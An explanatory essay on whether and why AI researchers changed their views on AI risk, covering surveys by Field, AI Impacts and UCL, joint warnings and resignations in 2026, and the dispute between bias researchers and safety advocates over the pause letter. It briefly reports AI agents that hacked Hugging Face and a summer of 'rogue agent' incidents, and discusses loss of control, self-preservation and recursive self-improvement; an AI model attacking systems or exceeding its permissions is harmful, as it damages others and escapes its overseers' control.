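Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery a thousand times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.5 times faster (1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 1,000)), because testing still takes eight years. Kapoor and colleagues don't accept the eight years as fixed, and they want to find out how to speed up testing too. Hinton's premature forecast about medical images is the sort of mistake they would expect from someone who looks only at capability.

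They apply similar reasoning to safety. Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show is titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*, which is their view. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they think society needs defences that work even when a model is misaligned or its user is malicious. Alignment is only one defence in their portfolio, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. In Bengio's formula, P(D) is the chance that defences hold, and they think people can do a lot to raise it.

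Bottlenecks slow down anyone who needs permission, such as a hospital waiting for a regulator, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need any. AI companies can also use their own models for research as soon as the models work. Slow adoption by the rest of society therefore gives limited protection against a system that acts through computer networks or against rapid progress inside a company. It gives more protection against a takeover that would require factories, armies or the cooperation of many institutions.

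By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and were starting a research organisation, STABL. Its agenda begins with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks where a computer can easily check success.

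That result is a good reason not to treat success in mathematics as proof of success everywhere. It is also early, and the researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve. Much of AI research does have a measurable goal, such as a lower error rate or faster code, so agents could automate much of the work before they learn to write a good paper.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

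Famous sceptics have usually heard the arguments for alignment many times, but ordinary researchers may not have. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies, two-thirds of them from academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

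Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give the average rating in each group:

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
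| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that someone could always switch it off, and that others exaggerated the risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect it to have drives for self-preservation and to prioritize safety research. The clusters are loose, since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, which means at least a fifth thought both.

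The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them, probably seven, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers. The gap looks larger on whether we could always turn AI off. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could, compared with 41% of the rest.

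Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. But worried people are more likely to read about safety, and people who take jobs in safety have to learn its vocabulary, either of which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and worry.

As a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. By that stage 87 people remained, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result counts against the idea that a five-minute explanation is enough to persuade sceptics,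 but the experiment didn't test the effect of months of study.

The well-known cases suggest that knowing the arguments is not enough to persuade researchers. Bengio and Aaronson knew of them for years before changing their work, and LeCun has debated them with Russell and still rejects them. Unfamiliarity may well explain some of the scepticism in Field's sample, but the correlation is too weak to explain most of it.

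### Company laboratories and universities

Where researchers work also seems to matter. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who accepted, out of 182 invited to discuss automated AI research. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

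Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations, so the sample was not random. Krueger was not neutral, though the team deliberately sought people who disagreed. The interviews are therefore more useful for learning people's reasons than for estimating how many people are on each side.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched one old objection after another turn out to be false. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that someone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked looking like "a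 bit of a crackpot".

Staff at AI companies have reasons to overestimate the technology. Participants pointed out that people who believe in it tend to leave universities for these companies, and that the companies have to impress investors. But staff also have information that outsiders lack, and this gap may grow. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, which would leave academics judging the technology by weaker versions. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25.

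Some of the forecasts can already be checked. One company researcher said that if the current trend held, models might be about five doublings away from handling a task that takes a person 40 hours. That implies they could handle tasks of 40 ÷ 2⁵, or 1.25, hours at the time. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend has continued.

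The academics mainly doubted that AI could come up with good research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying out research, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but even experts struggle to tell them apart. Models have since supplied the ideas for new proofs, which weakens this objection in mathematics. However, a proof-checker can reject a bad proof within minutes, while a bad research programme in AI may use up months of computing time before anyone is sure it is bad.

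## How many AI researchers have changed their priorities?

No large survey of AI researchers appears to have included a question about whether their priorities have changed. The available surveys measure what researchers expect, want or fear, and two of the biggest seem to contradict each other. The typical researcher in one gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but only 3.4% of researchers in the other named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI.

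### Three surveys with the same questions

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares the first three surveys. In 2016 and 2022, the group wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

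| | 2016 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome (such as human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
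| Year by which human-level AI has an even chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

"Human-level AI" here means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. The questions about good and bad outcomes asked respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point.

Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, too much to be explained by chance. It rose another two points by 2023, but that increase could easily be due to chance, since only 263 people answered the question in 2022. Most of the measured change therefore came before ChatGPT was released.

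The date by which AI researchers expected human-level AI came forward by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in little more than a year. Hinton and Bengio were evidently not alone in revising their forecasts in 2023.

But on the whole, their colleagues didn't come to share their alarm. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%, so a few extreme answers can't explain the drop in the mean. Researchers also gave slightly lower odds to extremely good outcomes, which suggests that many had moved towards expecting more moderate ones. Unlike Bengio, who had concluded from an early date that the danger was urgent, most of the field seems to have accepted an earlier date without seeing more danger.

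Even the steady 5% is less certain than it looks. Grace and colleagues cite a separate 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, in which the median was 2%.

### What researchers wanted more of

The 70% who wanted more safety research may not have been thinking of alignment. AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, so the 70% could include people who wanted more audits of face recognition. In 2023 it gave half the respondents an extra example, about bias in AI, and the results were the same for both halves.

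Other questions dealt more closely with alignment. AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Both ratings had risen since 2016. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many had apparently come to see alignment as important, but not as the top priority.

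The 2023 survey also listed eleven troubling scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These five drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the most people:

- false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- manipulation of public opinion (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
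- worse economic inequality (71%)

When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by "extreme" concern alone, bias that makes unjust situations worse came sixth, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. Both were in the middle of the list, so neither concern had replaced the other among AI researchers in general.

### People who did not answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to limit this by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and by paying respondents $50. The *FAQ* also reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions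 about extinction.

Respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The overall figure is therefore not due to people who were already committed to worrying about AI, but some of the answers behind it came from people who had thought little about the subject.

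Some people declined to take part because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had asked in 2015 for more work on nearer risks, declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts later invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part, and only twelve did. Two of them wanted to prevent the effects they expected such surveys to have, including more attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve answers prove very little, but a survey that puts off the people who care most about present harms will undercount them.

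### One worry each

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as prophets by asking them for probabilities, which hid their uncertainty. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words.

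The team emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review, and offered no payment. It analysed 4,260 completed surveys, or 4.3% of the people invited. (The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started.) Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the question about their main worry. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories and could put one answer into as many as three. These are the four largest categories and some others that matter here:

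| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

One researcher in thirty puts extinction first, a figure that O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy. This is fair up to a point, since someone who knew the field only from headlines would expect a much higher share.

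But with so many categories, every share is bound to be small, so the 4.5% for bias doesn't show that AI researchers don't care about it. The total for long-term risk also depends on how the team grouped the answers, since it counted "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from alignment and existential risk. The five shares add up to 12%, but one answer could fall into several categories, so the share of people who named at least one of the five is somewhere between 4% and 12%.

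The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* draws a stronger conclusion than its data support. The survey question asked for each person's greatest worry, so it can't show how many people were worried about extinction but more worried about something else.

In the survey, women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%). Even among the roughly half of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask when respondents expected it to arrive, so "inevitable" could mean a century from now.

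Neither team is neutral. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, but they work in science and technology studies, one of the fields from which AI ethics grew. They conclude that policymakers should work on risks the public already cares about "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That conclusion doesn't follow from a survey of worries, which can't measure how dangerous anything is. AI Impacts objects that O'Donovan and colleagues got a much lower response rate and excluded a fifth of their completed surveys. AI Impacts did better on response rate, but the open question used by O'Donovan and colleagues is less likely to suggest answers to respondents.

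### How a 5% risk fits with a 3.4% worry

The two results are easy to reconcile. Suppose 100 researchers each give human extinction a 5% chance and are also sure that AI is already spreading misinformation. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, but perhaps none of them would mention it when asked for their greatest worry.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the same researchers who gave a 5% median also ranked false information as their top concern. Both teams found general optimism too. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and in the London survey only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The two samples probably held similar opinions, and the teams emphasised different parts of them.

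A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Someone who took that number seriously might be expected to name extinction first, but most respondents evidently don't treat their estimates that way. They may think the danger is too far off to worry about, since the 5% had no deadline and the median date for human-level AI was 2047. They may also have chosen 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

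The survey's wording is another reason for caution. AI Impacts asked random groups of researchers different questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which everyone survives. The median probability was 5% in the group asked about AI causing this in any way, and 10% in the group asked about it happening because people couldn't control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The second median was probably higher because mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

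The timeline estimates also vary with how the question is asked. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and their answers put a 50% chance of human-level AI 34 years away. Others gave a year for each of several probabilities, and their answers put it 17 years away. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which sounds much the same as every task, but the answer was 2116 instead of 2047. The change over time seems more reliable than any single date, because even the later of the two 2023 estimates for human-level AI was earlier than the combined estimate for 2022.

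Expertise in building AI doesn't make people good forecasters of it. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take about twenty years longer to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics than to write a bestselling novel. AI has since solved several such problems.

### Surveys after 2024

Both surveys are also old for this field. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, which could have shown whether the shift in timelines continued. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The group does not appear to have published them.

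More recent surveys are smaller or include people who aren't AI researchers. In Field's 2025 survey, more than three-quarters of respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 111 people took part. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Those thresholds are low enough that a badly designed control system in a chemical plant could meet them, so the forecast is weak evidence of concern about alignment.

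The panel's design is more promising than this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the institute tracks its forecasters' views from month to month. A similar panel of AI researchers could show directly how many had changed their minds.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% said faster progress and 27% said the current speed. If the two groups were alike, opinion changed considerably in three years.

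That is plausible after a summer of incidents with rogue agents, but this percentage is weak evidence until we know who answered and what the alternatives were. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a somewhat slower pace with people who want no more large models at all. According to Sandle's summary, unease is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners, but by AI Impacts' figures this was already true in 2016.

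Survey answers can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given. Some of the gap may reflect slight differences in the question and two years of progress in AI, but most of it probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

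### Signatures

The same problem is worse in collective statements, because only people who agree sign them. These statements show that a view has supporters, sometimes eminent ones, but not how many colleagues read the text and didn't sign it.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement changed what a respectable researcher could say in public. It is much weaker evidence of what researchers believed, since someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. Because it proposed no policy, Hinton could also sign it without changing his mind about the pause letter, which he had declined to sign.

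*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, had 1,386 signatories at the later of two counts. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* says there is "a real risk" that capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

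These signatories are closer to the technology than the average survey respondent, and many work for companies that a slowdown would hurt, so their support is more significant than that of someone with nothing to lose. But their chief executives and chief scientists had also signed, so they weren't defying their employers. The 1,386 signatories can't be expressed as a meaningful percentage of researchers, because the statement was also open to other employees, at companies ranging from small laboratories to Google.

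Signatories' reasons varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, wrote that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Someone could sign for that reason to tell others about a belief they had held for years.

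### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

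Several researchers at leading companies backed him. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, gave the estimate that made headlines, a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade. He added that the risk from present models was low. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

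Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number makes a personal guess look authoritative. She is right that Hubinger's 10% doesn't come from data the way a car accident rate does. Her own article also shows how quickly these estimates get distorted, because it changes his "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

Later that month, 22 authors jointly warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself, according to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026). *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) describes them as some of AI's top minds. They cited new evidence that, at Anthropic, AI wrote less than a tenth of the code that developers accepted in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. They also cited the share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising,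 which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Respondents in 2023 and 2024 answered before this evidence existed, which is another reason not to read their answers as the field's opinion today.

Still, some of the 22 had already signed earlier warnings. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement in 2023, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Meta's Dawn Song signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Adding up the names on successive warnings would therefore count many people more than once.

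### Converts, newcomers and long-standing believers

A field's average opinion can change without anybody changing their mind, if new people arrive with different views. This could explain much of the rise in support for safety research. From its response rates, AI Impacts must have invited about 1,600 authors in 2016 and about 4,300 in 2022. Suppose that everyone from 2016 was still publishing in 2022 and that none of them had moved, so that 49% of them still wanted more priority for safety research. They would make up about 38% of the later group, and the newcomers would make up the other 62%. To reach the 68% that AI Impacts found:

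(0.38 × 49%) + (0.62 × 79%) ≈ 68%

If 79% of the newcomers favoured more safety research, which is high but not absurd, it is possible that nobody from 2016 changed their mind. If the newcomers held the same views as everyone else, about one in five established researchers, on net, must have switched to favouring more safety research. We cannot tell from the surveys which case is right, because AI Impacts surveyed a new sample of researchers each time.

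Turnover is a much weaker explanation for the change in timelines. Few people join or leave a field in fourteen months, and in 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the whole sample. Thousands of researchers probably brought their forecasts forward in that period. This shift is the best evidence in any of these surveys that many researchers changed their minds, but it concerns when human-level AI will arrive, not what people should work on.

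Many of the most prominent signatories had been worried all along. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three others ten years earlier. Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of superintelligent machines before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Hubinger came to Anthropic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit where he had worked on alignment. Nanda is younger and began his career in safety research, so he adds to the number of people who hold this view but did not change his priorities.

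Some researchers who were already worried about long-term risk now think it could arrive sooner. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has worked on alignment for most of his career. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". A survey that recorded only whether researchers were worried would miss this kind of change.

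Coxon is harder to classify. He left a job making models more capable, so in practice his priorities changed. But he also said that many colleagues kept doing the same work while privately afraid, and he may have done so himself for some time before he resigned.

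## Why did many researchers of bias object?

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, lists research on the risks of AI in its first footnote. The first paper listed is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without understanding them. All four publicly objected to the letter within days of its publication.

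The institute had asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, developers and outside experts would agree on shared safety rules that independent auditors could enforce. Other AI development could continue.

In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wanted regulation of what companies were already doing. They wrote that the letter did not address the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the flood of synthetic media or the concentration of power.

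| | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Stop for at least six months | No request for a pause, but regulation of what companies choose to build |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | People should always know when they are looking at it |
| Checks on companies | New regulators, independent audits and certification | Disclosure of training data and model designs |
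| Harm from AI | Legal liability | Companies answer for what their systems produce |
| Work | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices |
| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | The people most affected should have a say, including gig workers, artists and immigrants |

The two sides wanted much of the same regulation. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the letter's call for watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They went too far in saying the letter addressed no present harm, since its first question is whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda. But it doesn't mention discrimination or the workers who label data for AI companies, and its most striking language is about nonhuman minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

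The Future of Life Institute answered its critics on the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) calls discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers "deeply concerning", and notes that the institute had supported the European Union's AI Act. In October 2023 the institute issued a second letter with Encode Justice, a youth group, about present and future harms. It could easily have included a paragraph on present harms in the first letter, though this wouldn't have satisfied critics who thought the idea of powerful digital minds was a fantasy.

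### Gebru's departure from Google

Some of the anger dated from 2020, when Gebru, who had co-written Gender Shades, led Google's ethical AI team with Mitchell. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the draft of *Stochastic Parrots* that they wrote with Bender and others. The draft set out four risks:

- Training large models uses a great deal of energy, and the resulting climate change hits poor communities hardest.
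- The training text is too large for anyone to check for racist and sexist material.
- Work on these models takes effort away from systems that might really understand language or need less data.
- Fluent text easily fools people.

Gebru and her co-authors also gave an example of software misleading people by accident. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested him.

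Google refused to have its name on the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote that the paper left out too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the team had allowed only a day for internal review, and that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), she had asked, among other things, who had criticised the paper. Gebru says she was still trying to negotiate when Google fired her.

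MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that by mid-December, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling Google's treatment of Gebru "unprecedented research censorship". Dean apologised in 2021 for how Google handled her exit, but the company still maintains that she resigned. Google also forced Mitchell out.

In both accounts, Google refused to back research critical of a technology central to its business. The researchers who spoke up for Gebru remembered which of their colleagues had stayed silent.

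### Hinton's comparison

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, a CNN interviewer asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Gebru. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* quotes him as answering that their concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. He also thought it was easier to voice concerns after leaving the company.

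Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called this "stunning" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had helped organise Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. She left the company in 2019, and says she was forced out, though Google says she chose to go. She thinks the harms AI already does to Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers are existential for them. Mitchell told O'Brien that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to skip over discrimination and worry about something further off.

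Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker meant a threat to particular people. In his sense he was right that a takeover would be worse, but how much attention a possible disaster deserves also depends on how likely it is and what anyone can do about it. Hinton later gave Rolling Stone a better answer, still ranking takeover as the more serious threat but saying that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

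A separate complaint concerns Hinton's silence. He told the magazine that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and hadn't commented because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. That is a reasonable excuse for not taking her side on the details. Whittaker replies that people who keep quiet while a company punishes its critics help to make criticism dangerous. Anyone who fears losing control of AI should agree with her, because employees are often the first to learn that a model is dangerous. But Hinton's conduct in 2020 is not evidence for or against his views on AI.

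In her July 2023 post *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, Bender denied that these quarrels had split a field, because in her view there had never been a single field (Bender, 2023). The separate origins of AI ethics and AI safety support her view, although a few researchers, such as Samuel Bowman, have worked on both bias and alignment.

Bias researchers had warned about language models for years, and in two well-known cases they lost their jobs for it. Then Hinton's own warning made the front page of The New York Times. Whittaker summed up the public reaction as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". That reaction helps explain the researchers' resentment, since they hadn't lost colleagues to a rival cause.

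### Warnings as advertising

One objection is that talk of dangerously powerful AI helps to sell it, because a warning that a product may become too powerful to control also suggests to investors that it is powerful. Gebru and Mitchell made a version of this argument in June 2022, before ChatGPT. They wrote that companies were promoting the idea that their models could reason and comprehend, and that "there are profit motives for these narratives" (AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022)). Bender said more bluntly in January 2026 that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026)).

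Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss because it doesn't threaten profits. Either people keep control of AI and the profits continue, or they lose control and profits no longer matter. But an investigation into a biased hiring tool could cost the company money this year.

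The idea that these warnings were advertising fits the extinction statement quite well, because signing it did not commit the company heads whom Goudarzi (2023) lists among its signatories to anything. It fits the pause letter badly, because companies rarely advertise by asking governments to halt production, and a pause would have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model.

Critics of the letter also suspected the motives of Elon Musk, a rival of OpenAI. He had left OpenAI on bad terms in 2018, and the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The connection was worth pointing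 out, but the institute's staff wrote the letter, with advice from Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, and Musk's reasons for signing it can't explain why they worked on it.

The charge is weakest against academics. Hinton had just left Google, and Bengio was the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who had never taken a job with a technology giant. Whittaker points out that Hinton had invested in AI start-ups. But Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of one of them, Cohere, evidently didn't think Hinton's warnings were good for business. He told O'Brien that talk of an extinction-level event was harmful to practical policymaking.

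Bristow and colleagues note that companies can use stories about uncontrollable AI to make money whether or not the stories are true. Drug companies similarly profit from making people worry about diseases, many of which are real. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, and a useful way to test the speaker's sincerity is to see whether they support measures that would cost their own company money.

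### Blame for machines or for companies

Gebru and colleagues also argued that describing software as a mind "misattributes agency", because responsibility belongs to the people who build a system. Saying that a chatbot "goes rogue" can make its maker look like a bystander. On its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the movement behind the push to build human-level AI of using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

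This kind of language leaves out the human decisions behind some present harms. Rolling Stone India reports that content moderators in Kenya, some of whom took home as little as $1.32 an hour, watched videos of murder, rape and child abuse so that ChatGPT could learn what to filter out. A company needed this work done, and people, not a machine, made the decisions about it, including the pay.

The pause letter's use of "we" has a similar fault. The letter asks whether "we" should automate away all the jobs and whether "we" should develop nonhuman minds, but only a handful of companies were in a position to do either.

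Still, someone can fear losing control of a system and also blame its owner. A person who keeps a tiger is more responsible for what it does than a person who keeps a cat, because they knew the tiger was hard to control. The letter asked for liability for harm caused by AI, and the same reasoning applies to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026. The agents broke the rules, but OpenAI is still responsible for having built and run them.

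The objection is therefore a good criticism of language but a weak one of alignment research, which studies how a builder's choices lead to behaviour the builder didn't want. Careless language matters in court and in politics, where a company may well say that nobody could have predicted what its model did. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's ethics team, thinks that companies exaggerate how mysterious their systems are and that outside inspection would dispel the mystery. She is partly right, because outsiders can measure how a model treats different groups, but access to a large network's code and weights doesn't by itself explain why the network gave a particular answer.

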